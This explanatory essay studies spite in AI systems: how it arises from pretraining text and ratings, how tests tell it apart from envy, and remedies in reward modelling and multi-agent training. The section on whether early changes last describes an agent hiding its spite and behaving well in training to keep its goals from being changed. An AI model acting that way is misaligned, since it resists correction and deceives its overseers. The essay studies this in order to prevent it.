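A model is more likely to learn general spite from its training text than from human ratings. Novels, court reports and online arguments are full of people who want others to suffer, and a base model learns to continue all of them. Developers also use many orders of magnitude more text than ratings, and few raters would approve of hurting someone who had done nothing wrong.

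Kumar and colleagues nearly eliminated a model's preference for helping its user by training copies of it on invented documents about exploitative users, without anyone rating responses. Besides playing games, the models chose between pairs of tasks that would benefit different people. The original model clearly favoured helping its user over helping a third party, with a preference score of 1.57. The copies scored 0.15, which is still above zero, so they had become nearly indifferent between the user and a stranger, not hostile to the user.

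The effect of ratings also depends on the text the base model learned from. In the formula for training with a penalty, the new probability of a response depends on its original probability as well as its score. In the swindler case, the vengeful response leads by 0.32 and its odds rise 25-fold. The trained model gives that response about one time in 400 if the base model would have given it one time in 10,000, but 86% of the time if the base model would have given it one time in five. A narrow majority for revenge can therefore do a lot of harm, but only if the text has already made revenge a fairly common answer.

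Ratings therefore probably suppress most of the spite that models pick up from text, with retribution as the main exception. The ratings are least reliable in situations that raters seldom see. Few raters, for example, have judged how an AI system should treat a rival system that cheated it halfway through a long negotiation. In such cases, the language model relies on habits it learned from text. The reward model's score also depends partly on text, because developers built the reward model from a language model.

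Comparing a base model with its post-trained version on the same requests would help show where any vengefulness comes from. If the post-trained version recommends revenge against wrongdoers more often than the base model, post-training has increased it. If both recommend revenge equally often, the pretraining text is the more likely source, and cleaning up the preference ratings would do little to reduce it.

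## Tests that tell spite from other motives

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version is useful only if the test measures spite rather than something similar. Psychologists and economists have two standard tests of how people value money that goes to others. In both, participants choose how to split money with a stranger who cannot respond.

### The slider and its angle

Social Value Orientation is the weight a person gives to other people's outcomes relative to their own. Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, introduced a test of it called the slider, which has six main items. Each item is a range of splits between the respondent and an anonymous other. These are the two ends of each range, as listed by Liu, Stivers and colleagues (2024), in *Wherefore art thou competitors*, with one invented respondent's choices (the respondent's own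 amount comes first):

| Item | One end | Other end | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85, 85 | 85, 15 | 85, 15 |
| 2 | 85, 15 | 100, 50 | 91, 28 |
| 3 | 50, 100 | 85, 85 | 85, 85 |
| 4 | 50, 100 | 85, 15 | 85, 15 |
| 5 | 100, 50 | 50, 100 | 100, 50 |
| 6 | 100, 50 | 85, 85 | 100, 50 |

This respondent takes 91 on average and leaves the other 40.5. The score is an angle:

angle = arctan((other's average − 50) / (own average − 50))

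The angle here is arctan(−9.5/41), or −13.05 degrees. Murphy and colleagues call people competitive below −12.04 degrees, individualistic from there to 22.45, prosocial up to 57.15 and altruistic above that.

Item 2 is the only item in which harming the other person means giving up some of your own payoff. Choosing 85, 15 over 100, 50 gives up 15 to take 35 from the other. Someone who does this, and takes the largest possible lead in every other item, has an angle of −16.26. Someone who makes the same choices but takes 100, 50 in item 2 has an angle of −7.82 and counts as individualistic. They still cut the other to 15 in item 1, where they can do so without reducing their own payoff. The −12.04 cut-off is halfway between these two angles. If the respondent in the table had moved one notch in item 2, to 93, 33, their angle would have been −11.84 and they would no longer count as competitive.

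The slider therefore misses moderate spite. Someone with a fixed weight w on the other's money sacrifices anything in item 2 only if w is below about −0.43. A person with a w of −0.3, who would pay 1 to destroy 5 of a stranger's money, scores −7.82. An older test, the Triple Dominance Measure, can detect somewhat weaker spite. One of its items offers 480 each, 540 for oneself and 280 for the other, or 480 for oneself and 80 for the other. Choosing the last option, and its equivalent in at least six of the nine items, requires a w below −0.3.

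Liu and colleagues gave both tests to 8,021 people in 31 countries and regions. The older test classified 13.7% as competitive and the slider 2.7%. They attribute the difference partly to the lack of a competitive option in many slider items. The higher threshold in item 2 probably contributes too.

A respondent who gives up some of their own payoff in item 2 may want a bigger lead, but cannot be acting out of envy, because they are ahead at every point. The six items also cannot detect envy, because someone who only minds being behind makes the same choices as a selfish person.

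Carelessness is unlikely to produce a competitive score. Random choices from the listed options give an average angle of about 23 degrees, close to the boundary between individualistic and prosocial, so a spiteful person who answers carelessly will probably look kinder than they are. *Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives* found that the slider sorts random answers unevenly among its categories but gives more consistent results on retesting than the alternatives.

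### Choices from ahead and from behind

*The geometry of distributional preferences and a non-parametric identification approach* (Kerschbamer, 2015) proposed a test that separates envy from spite by asking people to choose both when they could fall behind someone else and when they could get ahead. One option is always an equal split, such as 10 each. In half the questions, the alternative gives the other person 15 and the respondent 8, 9, 10, 11 or 12. In the other half, the other person gets 5 and the respondent again gets between 8 and 12. In each half, the researcher looks for the amount at which the respondent first gives up the equal split.

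| Type | To let the other have 15 | To cut the other to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | needs about 10 | needs about 10 |
| Envious | needs more than 10 | needs about 10 |
| Inequality-averse | needs more than 10 | needs more than 10 |
| Spiteful | needs more than 10 | accepts less than 10 |
| "Kick-down" | needs about 10 | accepts less than 10 |

Suppose a person can keep an equal split of 10 each or accept a different one. If the weight they put on the other person's payoff, w, is −0.3, they turn down 11 for themselves and 15 for the other person but accept 12 and 15. They also accept 9 and 5, giving up 1 to take 5 from the other person and end up ahead.

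The full scheme has nine types, including the kick-down type, who is harsh only towards people with less. In Kerschbamer's experiment, fewer than 7% of people made choices consistent with spite. About 95% were at least as kind when ahead as when behind, unlike the kick-down type.

The test assumes that a person's attitude to the other person depends only on who is ahead. In *How to elicit distributional preferences*, Krawczyk and Le Lec modified the test to check this assumption and found that it generally holds. Kerschbamer also assumes that everyone would rather both people get more than both get less, which rules out a w of −1 or below. His spiteful type includes people who want status or a larger lead.

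### Removing one motive at a time

Kerschbamer argues for measuring such preferences in a neutral setting where the other person cannot act, because beliefs about that person's intentions would otherwise affect the choices. Researchers can also start with a richer setting and remove features from it, which shows what caused the harm.

Suppose a chooser has 10 units and can pay 1 to destroy 5 of another player's 20. The two will meet again, others are watching, and the instructions announce a winner. The researcher then makes these changes one after another, keeping each one in place:

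| Change | Rival motive it removes |
|---|---|
| The two never meet again, and the other has done nothing and cannot act | Deterrence, revenge and self-defence |
| The other has only 8, earned in the same way | Envy and fairness |
| Nobody learns what the chooser did | Reputation |
| The instructions don't mention winning, rivals or scores | Obeying the prompt |
| The price rises in steps from 0.5 to 3 | Carelessness |

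Hiding people's choices can reduce harm when they harm others to look tough. It can also increase harm when they hold back to look kind, as many of the students Bauer and colleagues studied seem to have done when their choices were traceable.

The wording matters most for language models, because a prompt can supply the motive directly. The persona prompt in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) defines a competitive individual as someone who "seeks to minimize the other persons outcomes". A model that harms others after reading this may just be following instructions. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* makes the opposite mistake by leaving competitive motives out of the possible results, on the grounds that its agents maximise their own payoff without reasoning about the gap between their payoff and others'.

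Raising the price of destroying the other player's units helps distinguish a preference from random mistakes. A chooser who puts a weight (w) of −0.3 on the other player's payoff should pay up to 1.5 to destroy 5 units, so they pay at prices of 0.5 and 1 but not at 2 or 3. A chooser who presses one of the two buttons at random in 10% of trials, and otherwise never pays, will pay in 5% of trials at every price. It also helps to add two more buttons at the same prices, one that gives the other player 5 units and one that destroys 5 units belonging to nobody, because someone who is bored or confused will press these as well.

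The result would count as spite if the chooser still pays to harm the other party under all five changes, pays less often as the price rises, and presses neither extra button. If the harm stops when the other party becomes poorer, the likely motive was envy or fairness. The order of the changes also affects the result. A chooser who is both envious and eager to follow the prompt may keep paying until the changes have removed both motives, so the drop at one step doesn't measure the strength of the motive removed at that step.

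None of the steps rules out a desire for a larger lead. To rule it out, a test needs a victim whom the chooser has no reason to compete with, such as the university in Bauer and colleagues' donation task.

### Preferences and mistakes in the same choices

Instead of testing for carelessness separately, Abels and colleagues developed a method in October 2026 that estimates a model's preferences and its errors together. It gives each option a value based on the player's own payoff, the partner's payoff, the gap between them and an effect on the environment. For a single decision, the probability of choosing an option is

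(1 − lapse) × e^(precision × option's value) / (sum of e^(precision × value) over all options) + lapse / (number of options)

A player with high precision nearly always picks the best option, except in lapses, when the choice is random. For longer games, the method also accounts for short-sighted planning and a tendency to repeat the last move.

Researchers gave Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B fifteen preference tests, including the slider and Kerschbamer's test. The models also played three games with scripted partners, and the prompt described the rules the partners followed. Without an assigned persona, the models valued the partner's money about as much as their own in the tests, but hardly at all in the games. Even in the final round, where planning ahead no longer matters, every model earned more for itself in every game than its test answers predicted.

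The researchers gave the models personas with set priorities, fitted the method to behaviour in one game and used it to predict choices in a different one. Its predictions were usually at least as good as those made by assuming that the model would act perfectly on its assigned priorities.

This version of the method cannot represent general spite, because the partner's share of the player's concern for money must be between 0 and 1. A player who likes a large gap wants the partner to have less when the player is ahead, but more when the player is behind. No setting represents a player who wants the partner to have less in both cases, so the method would treat some spiteful choices as errors. Allowing a negative share would fix this.

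### Choices that models have to carry out

Most tests of language models involve points the model never receives. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. Some models tended to pick an option because of where it appeared, so the researchers randomised the order and estimated this bias separately.

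The models were more likely to choose the shorter version of a task when the task was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear. The researchers estimated that a high rating on this feature cut the odds of a model choosing a question to about a sixth. More capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences.

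None of these tasks allowed a model to harm anyone, but the tedium result suggests a test in which harming another agent takes extra work. A model could choose between converting 20 temperatures and converting 40, where the longer job also deletes another agent's finished work. If it chose the longer job more often with the deletion than without it, it would be accepting extra work to cause a loss. Researchers would still need to check that the model believed the deletion was real.

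### Reading a price from a reward model

Researchers can measure how a reward model trades a user's money against someone else's loss, since the model has no money of its own to give up. Suppose a user asks how to close an account shared with a former flatmate who has done nothing wrong and whom the user will never see again. Two responses differ only in the outcome. In one, the user gets $500 and the flatmate gets $400. In the other, the user pays a $50 fee that eliminates the flatmate's share, so the user gets $450 and the flatmate gets nothing.

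Other pairs, which change only one person's money, show what each dollar is worth to the reward model. Suppose the score rises by 0.4 for every $100 the user gains, and by 0.1 for every $100 the flatmate loses. The harmful response then loses 0.2 for the fee and gains 0.4 for the flatmate's loss, so it leads by 0.2. At a fee of $100, the two responses would score the same. The reward model would be treating a $400 loss to the flatmate as worth $100 to the user, which is a w of −0.25:

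w = (score change per dollar to the other person) / (score change per dollar to the user)

A reward model that gives harmful responses lower scores would give a positive w. The figures here are invented, but even the harmful response's small lead of 0.2 would matter, because training with a penalty coefficient of 0.1 would multiply the odds of that response by about seven.

The earlier controls also apply here. The flatmate is already poorer than the user, so envy on the user's behalf cannot explain the score. The request must not ask for harm, or the reward model may just be rewarding obedience. In another pair, the fee should destroy money that belongs to nobody. Replacing the flatmate with someone who swindled the user would show how much of any effect is retribution.

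The wording has to match closely. In the reward model that Revel and colleagues audited, eloquence alone raised scores by about four times this lead. Researchers should therefore change only the amounts and repeat the test with many different stories.

### Strained raters and hidden disagreement

If a reward model did assign value to harm, the next step would be to look at its raters. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose auditing raters' working conditions, because stress or hours of distressing material might change what they prefer. Such changes average out if they are independent and go in no particular direction, but more data won't remove the effect if many raters work under the same strain and it shifts their preferences the same way.

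Suppose rested raters choose a vengeful response over the alternative 45% of the time and strained raters choose it 60% of the time. If half the labels come from strained raters, the vengeful response gets 52.5% of the choices. The reward model would then score it higher than the alternative, even though rested raters choose it less than half the time.

This is still a hypothesis. Public preference data seldom include the information needed to test it, such as each rater's workload, breaks and earlier tasks. A company that employs raters could have them judge the same pairs at the start and end of a shift. It could also give them Kerschbamer's test and see whether raters who accept a smaller payoff to leave a stranger with less than themselves choose more vengeful responses.

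The labels can reveal disagreement even without information about the raters. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that standard training ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count. If raters compare every pair equally often, each response's rank depends on how often it beats the alternatives on average.

Under this rule, a vengeful response can lose even when most raters rank it first. Suppose 60% of raters rank a vengeful response first, a firm one second and a mild one third, while 40% rank them firm, mild, vengeful. The vengeful response wins 60% of its comparisons. The firm one wins 40% of its comparisons with the vengeful response and 100% with the mild one, an average of 70%, so it gets the highest score. Whether a reward model favours revenge therefore depends partly on which other responses raters saw.

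Their alternative gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. Suppose half of raters would score a vengeful response at 2 and the other half at −2, while everyone would score a dull response at 0, a good one at 1 and a bad one at −1. The vengeful and dull responses each win half of their comparisons on average, so an ordinary reward model gives them the same score. The alternative gives the vengeful response a wider range than the dull one, because the vengeful response loses to the bad one half the time and the dull one never does.

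Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, where raters judged some pairs on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. They measured the fraction of the variation in scores that came from the responses themselves. In one version of the method, this was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 when they combined the two without telling the model which was which. The method therefore detected the conflict between the two criteria without labels for them.

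A wide range doesn't explain why raters disagree, but it is a reason to read the responses. The method would also miss spite that nearly all raters share, because they would agree. Matched pairs are better for finding shared spite.

### Familiar games, fragile wording and low stakes

A language model's training data may include descriptions of these tests. The slider test has been freely available for years, and a model that recognises it might give the answers it associates with a decent participant. To check for this, researchers can change the numbers and put the choice in an unfamiliar story, then see whether the answers change.

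Even without recognition, small changes in presentation affect the results. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) gave the slider to eight models, including GPT-5.4. The scores depended on the order of the options and on whether the prompt described the model as a participant or as an expert predicting a participant's choices. Saponara and colleagues conclude that the scores reflect the task more than any stable preference. Some models may also not have understood the game that accompanied the slider, since three of the eight passed its comprehension test less than 23% of the time. Abels and colleagues used only one description for each game, so nobody knows how much their estimates would change with another.

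Low stakes are harder to fix. In Murphy and colleagues' first study, each unit on the slider was worth half a Swiss franc, and only choices drawn in a lottery were paid out. Someone who wouldn't take a few francs from a stranger might still ruin a sibling financially in a dispute over an inheritance.

Tests can also easily miss rare motives. If a model harms nobody in 300 independent trials, researchers can be 95% confident that it harms someone less than about 1% of the time in that setting. But if a model harmed someone once in 10,000 conversations, those trials would have only a 3% chance of detecting it, and it could still cause harm often if millions of people used it. Researchers can raise the stakes in steps, as they do with the price, and see whether harm becomes more common. But they cannot put a real fortune at stake, and a model may treat an imaginary one as fiction.

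## Removing spite from data and training, and the costs

Developers can try to correct a reward model that rewards harm, but they may then overrule some of the people whose judgments they trained it on. Economists and philosophers faced a similar choice long before reward models existed, when they asked which preferences a society should try to satisfy.

### Whether spiteful preferences should count

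The economist John Harsanyi argued that morality means maximising everyone's combined utility, and that a person's own preferences are the final test of what is good for them. *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* still excludes "clearly antisocial preferences", such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even if a person would keep them after careful thought with all the facts. Harsanyi reasoned that moral duties rest on goodwill, and goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help that person hurt another.

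*Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019) describes a robot that maximises the combined utility of Alice and Bob. Each person's utility is their own well-being plus a "caring factor", w, times the other's well-being. If Alice's factor is −0.5 and Bob's is zero, the robot counts Alice's well-being in full and Bob's at half, just because Alice dislikes him. In a larger group, ten people with a factor of −0.1 towards Bob would reduce his weight to zero, and an eleventh would give the robot a reason to harm him. Russell thinks designers may reasonably make the robot give such preferences less weight, if they do so cautiously.

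Ignoring only the negative weights people place on others' welfare leaves a milder unfairness, because someone whose welfare ten other people each value at 0.1 times their own would count double. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng would ignore both malice and altruism where they make people's preferences diverge from their own welfare.

The political theorist Robert Goodin looked for reasons, which even a spiteful person might accept, to "launder" preferences by leaving some out when society counts what people want. People could agree to give up their wishes to interfere with others if everyone else does the same. Someone may also wish they were not envious, so ignoring their envy respects their deeper wish. Goodin preferred laundering to relying on rights alone because rights block bad outcomes only after everyone's wishes have been counted, and counting a wish to humiliate someone already insults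 that person. A developer has a similar choice between blocking vengeful responses from a finished model and keeping vengeful judgments out of its training.

The main objection to ignoring rank is that low rank causes real losses. In Card and colleagues' experiment, low-paid employees became less satisfied when they could look up their coworkers' pay. A tenant whose income hasn't changed can also lose a flat because other bidders got richer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, envy is widely seen as a symptom of people's tendency to judge their well-being by comparison. *The Value of Envy* argues that the purely negative view of envy is incomplete. Ignoring rank altogether would also hide the losses people cause each other by spending to get ahead.

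Those losses can count without treating another person's loss as good in itself. For example, a low-paid worker's distress is a reason to raise their pay. But Russell warns that envy and caring are hard to separate. Suppose Alice has a caring factor of 0.5 and also gains 0.2 for every unit of wellbeing by which she leads Bob, or loses 0.2 for every unit she is behind. Her utility is 1.2 × her own wellbeing + 0.3 × Bob's, so she makes the same choices as someone with a caring factor of 0.25 and no envy. Removing envy should leave Alice with a caring factor of 0.5 and the other person with 0.25, but we can't tell them apart from their choices.

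Developers also have to decide which preferences to exclude. Harsanyi excluded resentment, but people often resent real injustice, and a developer who deleted every resentful judgment would discard good complaints. Harsanyi acknowledged that nobody had a clear test for which interests are legitimate. He also wanted to set aside choices made in strong emotion. Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, called this inconsistent and a potential threat to liberty. Goodin relied on elections to keep officials from abusing the power to exclude preferences, but the public cannot vote out a company's data team. The safest rule is therefore to ignore only the value someone places on another's loss for its own sake, and still count that person's own losses and their concern for fairness and preventing further harm.

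### What a less spiteful bargainer gains and loses

Suppose two agents dispute 100 units. A fight would destroy 40, and each has an equal chance of winning the other 60. A selfish agent expects 30 from fighting, so it accepts any settlement that gives it 30 or more. An agent with weight w values a settlement of x at x + w(100 − x) and a fight at 30 + 30w. It therefore accepts x if

x ≥ (30 − 70w) / (1 − w)

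The table shows which settlements are possible, and what agent A gets if the two settle halfway between their limits.

| A's w | B's w | Least A accepts | Most B concedes | Halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 50 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 43.3 | 56.7 | 50 |
| −1 | −1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0 | −0.5 | 30 | 56.7 | 43.3 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 43.3 | 70 | 56.7 |

As mutual spite increases, the range of possible settlements shrinks from 40 to 13.3, and then to only an equal split. A narrower range makes it more likely that mistaken beliefs will lead to a fight. For example, if both agents wrongly believe they have a 65% chance of winning, two selfish agents each demand at least 39 and can still settle, but two agents with a w of −0.5 each demand at least 52.3, so they fight.

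The table also shows the danger of removing spite from only one side. If both agents start at −0.5 and A becomes selfish, A's share falls from 50 to 43.3. The change can still benefit A by preventing fights, which give A only 30 on average. If talks now always succeed, A gains overall if talks between the spiteful pair would have failed more than a third of the time, and loses if they would have failed less often.

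The Center on Long-Term Risk recognises this danger but expects it to be small, because other agents may not react much to the change. They may not know how spiteful an AI system is, or may have already committed to a demand. The example supports both points. If B wrongly thinks a spiteful A is selfish and offers it 35, A fights and gets 30 on average, so A gains nothing from hidden spite. If B demands 60 from everyone, a selfish A accepts the remaining 40, while an A with a w of −0.5 fights and again averages 30.

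This reply is weaker for widely used models, because a rival can test a public model thousands of times and find the lowest offer it accepts. Also, if most agents give in to a demand for 60, more rivals will learn to make that demand.

The Center on Long-Term Risk also argues that reducing spite matters most when developers have failed to give an AI system the goals they intended. If such a system gets a worse deal, people may lose nothing, and they still benefit if it fights less. This argument is persuasive, but developers must choose their training methods before they know whether they have failed. The Center thinks reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than harm. The example supports that judgment for hidden spite, but much less for spite that rivals can see and respond to.

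### Changing what agents compete for

Of the four routes to spite, the one through relative success has the most direct remedy. In the earlier group of five, the harmful agent scored 96 and the others averaged 95, so a developer who kept the top scorer would keep the harmful agent. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests selecting agents on absolute performance instead. If each candidate plays with its own set of partners and the developer compares candidates' scores across groups, a harmless candidate with 100 ranks above the harmful one with 96. The developer can still rank candidates, as long as no candidate can lower another's score.

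Absolute scoring doesn't prevent an agent from harming others when the harm raises its own score. Leibo and colleagues' agents learned from their own rewards and still attacked rivals when food was scarce. Spite can also raise an agent's own score by making rivals back down, as it did for the two firms.

Another proposal is to replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills. For example, instead of haggling over price alone, two agents could negotiate both price and delivery date. If early delivery is worth 30 to the buyer and costs the seller 10, agreeing to it creates 20 units of value. Each agent still has to work out what the other wants, but it no longer helps to want the other to lose. Human examples might teach the wrong lesson, because negotiators often overestimate how far their interests conflict.

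The Center on Long-Term Risk would also remove games like Chicken, where a player can benefit from being known to be spiteful. Removing only some of these games might achieve little, because agents in DiGiovanni and colleagues' simulations became spiteful even when the game that favoured spite was a small share of what they played. The Center makes an exception for zero-sum games that serve a safety purpose, such as debate, in which two models argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. Developers would also need evidence that the replacement tasks produce equally capable agents, and nobody seems to have collected it.

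### Rewarding agents for others' gains

Developers can also add a share of other agents' rewards to each agent's own. A small share is enough to discourage harm that lowers the agent's own reward, but it does much less to discourage harm that raises it. An agent that can take 5 units of reward from another will still do so unless the other's units count as much as its own.

*D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2022) lets agents learn how much of their losses to share. Each agent divides its own losses among the group, itself included, so that the others have a stake in how well it does. It occasionally tries a slightly different division and moves away from it if its losses grow. The method improved results for individuals and groups in several games, including a traffic network and a prisoner's dilemma. The researchers did not allow negative shares, so that agents would not learn incentives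 directly opposed to others. This rule prevents a negative w in the shared incentives, but it does not prevent an attack that brings the attacker more reward.

Most methods of this kind need to know exactly how much reward other agents receive, which real agents usually can't see. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, October 2026) removes this requirement. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then applies the same predictor to what other agents see and do to estimate what it would have earned in their place. These estimates can be part of the agent's reward or directly change how strongly training reinforces its actions.

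The experiments used three games. In one, at least three of five agents must pull a lever, losing 1 point each, before those waiting at a door can leave and gain 10 points each. Ordinary agents never learned to pull the lever, but the best of the new agents reached the maximum combined score of 17.

In a version of the river-cleaning game, agents that valued others' true rewards produced the most apples, about 1,530. But the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. Agents that estimated others' rewards and disliked being either behind or ahead produced about 12% less, but shared the work and the apples almost equally.

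The third game was the apple harvest in which agents can fine each other. Agents that valued others' estimated gains earned twice the ordinary agents' total. Agents that saw others' true rewards and disliked inequality averaged a total of −1,935, because they either nearly stopped harvesting or fined each other. Hughes and colleagues had found that envy could protect the harvest in a similar game, so its effect seems to depend heavily on the details. A simple concern for others' gains looks like a safer remedy for spite than a dislike of inequality, since envy gives agents a reason to do harm.

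The estimates could be wrong when agents saw only part of the map. Inequality-averse agents then reacted to inequalities that didn't exist, and cooperation collapsed. Agents also assumed that others valued apples as they did. When two of the five agents valued apples twice as much, groups still cooperated but didn't give those two more apples. The researchers did not test whether the method reduces spite. An agent with a negative w could use the same estimates to find what would hurt others most.

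### Instructions, filters and matched pairs

For language models, developers can try to change raters' judgments through instructions before those judgments reach the reward model. The instructions only need to persuade enough raters to change the majority. In the earlier swindler example, 60% of raters favoured revenge, and training multiplied the odds of the vengeful response by 25. If instructions persuade a quarter of the raters who favoured revenge to judge differently, support falls to 45%. The vengeful response then gets 46% of the choices, and training divides its odds by about five.

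Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, found that instructions can change how people judge. People compared two short drives by a simulated vehicle, and the researchers tried to get them to use a particular standard, such as the points earned or the quality of the driver's decisions. Training people to apply the standard worked well, while changing only the question helped for only some standards. On a new task, people taught one of the standards no longer followed it, possibly because they were tired. Raters trained on examples about neighbours may therefore judge differently when they read about business rivals.

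They also cite earlier studies in which people changed their answers when they believed an AI system would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgments to teach it better norms. Goodin had noticed that people also tend to set aside selfish wishes when they make political decisions together. Telling raters what their answers are for might therefore remove some spite. But it could also make them report what they think a machine should value instead of what they prefer themselves, which is a drawback if developers want to know raters' own preferences.

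Filtering happens after raters have made their choices. If a developer removes only the vengeful choices, the remaining data will make raters look unanimous. If the developer removes every request about wrongdoers, the reward model has to score such requests using what it learned from other requests and ordinary text, which may bring back the spite the filter was meant to remove.

Adding examples avoids that gap. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used this method against five faults, including jargon, vagueness and flattery. They took pairs in which neither response contained the fault and used GPT-4o to rewrite the rejected response to add it. They trained reward models to prefer the original chosen response to the rewritten one. On average, the models' disagreement with the majority of human judges fell from 39.4% of test pairs to 32.5%, and their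 scores on a general benchmark hardly changed.

| Fault | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | down 22.8 points |
| Jargon | down 17.1 points |
| Length | down 3.4 points |
| Flattery | up 3.8 points |
| List formatting | up 4.7 points |

The last two got worse because the original models did not favour those features more than people did, so the training overcorrected. Training against spite could also overcorrect. A reward model that already penalises hostility might learn to reject any response that leaves someone worse off, including advice to report a fraud. Developers could guard against this by adding pairs in which the right response harms someone to prevent a greater loss.

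The method also needs a change to isolate spite. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs, the preferred response was already better before the rewrite, so a model can choose it without detecting the fault. In a clearer pair, both responses would give the same advice, and one would add a sentence recommending further harm for no benefit.

People mostly disliked vagueness and jargon, so correcting the models' preference for them brought the models closer to human judgment. Correcting a taste for revenge could move a model further from human judgment if most raters share that taste. Agreement with raters would then be the wrong measure of success, and the developer would be excluding a preference that raters hold, the kind of exclusion Harsanyi defended.

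### Fine-tuning on a chosen preference

Developers can also train a model on decisions that follow a formula instead of on raters' judgments. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-4o in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. They calculated the best choices in simple economic games for a selfish player and for a "moral" player, who also considers what would happen if everyone acted the same way. They then trained one version of the model on each set of choices and the reasoning behind them.

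The selfish and moral versions both became more consistent in the games, and the differences between them carried over to other tasks. In a market with two sellers, when the prompt encouraged competition, the selfish version charged the Nash price and the moral version charged much less. When the prompt hinted at collusion, all three models charged more than the Nash price, with the moral version charging the least and the original GPT-4o the most.

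The moral version's low prices are surprising. Choosing the price that would be best for the two sellers if both charged it should lead to higher prices, because both would earn more. The model may have learned to take buyers into account as well. Its low prices also hurt its rival, as a spiteful seller's would.

A developer could use the same method with choices based on a w of zero or slightly above. But these results suggest that a model trained on a few games may learn something other than the formula, so the developer would also need to test it in unfamiliar situations.

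### Deterrence without a taste for punishment

Any of these remedies could go too far and produce an agent that never punishes anyone. The Center on Long-Term Risk wants AI systems to stay able to deter others without valuing punishment in itself. People are a poor model for this because they don't seem to consider deterrence consciously when they take revenge, according to a review by Jackson and colleagues that the Center cites.

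An agent that punishes only to deter would choose the smallest punishment that makes cheating unprofitable. Suppose cheating gains 2 points, each round of punishment takes 2 points from the cheater, and the victim notices half of all cheating. Two rounds take 4 points from a cheater who is caught, or 2 on average, which only cancels the gain. Three rounds take 3 on average, which is enough to deter cheating.

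A threat to punish cheating in the last round isn't credible, because punishment leaves the victim worse off and can't improve later rounds. A rival who knows this will ignore the threat. Real spite can be useful because it makes the threat credible, but agents could use a deposit instead. Suppose each gives 5 units to a neutral third party and forfeits them if caught cheating. If cheating is caught half the time, a cheater loses 2.5 units on average, more than the 2 gained by cheating. The victim doesn't need to want revenge or carry out the punishment, but both agents need someone they trust to hold the deposits and judge who cheated.

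A selfish agent could also protect itself in the dispute over 100 units by following a fixed rule. If the agent commits to refusing anything below 43.3, it has the same bargaining position as an agent with a w of −0.5. However, the selfish agent has no wish to harm the rival in other situations, and its developer can change the rule without changing what the agent values. Fixed rules can still cause fights, because two agents that both insist on at least 55 units can never settle.

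To keep such rules from turning into a taste for punishment, training has to include situations that trigger them. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests searching for situations that provoke conflict and penalising spiteful behaviour there. An agent would lose reward if it kept punishing after the other side had made amends, or when nobody could learn of the punishment. Developers would also need examples of justified punishment, or agents might learn never to punish.

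### Whether early changes last

The Center on Long-Term Risk focuses on preferences because agents tend to protect them. An agent that wants something has a reason to resist changes that would make it want something else. Shaping an agent's preferences well early on is therefore valuable, and early mistakes are hard to undo.

How long an early change lasts depends on how training shapes goals. In one scenario, an agent picks up rough motives early, such as "harm anyone who takes my resources", and these later develop into a lasting goal. Once the agent understands that it is in training, it may behave well to stop training from changing that goal. Removing spite-promoting tasks from early training could then have a permanent effect, while penalising spiteful behaviour later might only teach the agent to hide its spite. For early removal to work, developers must predict which motives a task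 produces and what goal those motives will turn into.

In the other scenario, the outcome depends only on the final training objective and the kinds of solution neural networks tend to find, so later training erases early differences. Developers would then have to remove rewards for spite from the objective itself. They would also depend on training not favouring agents that only pretend to share that objective.

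Training may weaken spite without fully removing it. In Christian, Thompson and colleagues' reward models, differences inherited from the original language models shrank with training but did not always disappear. Those models score text and do not pursue goals, so the result is weak evidence about an agent that tries to protect its motives.

A direct test would be to train two copies of an agent, starting one in games that reward spite and the other in games that don't, and then give both the same long period of harmless training. If the first copy still gave up more reward to harm strangers in unfamiliar situations, its early motives would have lasted. Varying the length of the harmless training would show how quickly they fade. Nobody appears to have run this experiment for spite. Until someone does, developers have reason to remove incentives for spite throughout training and to repeat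 the tests after each stage.
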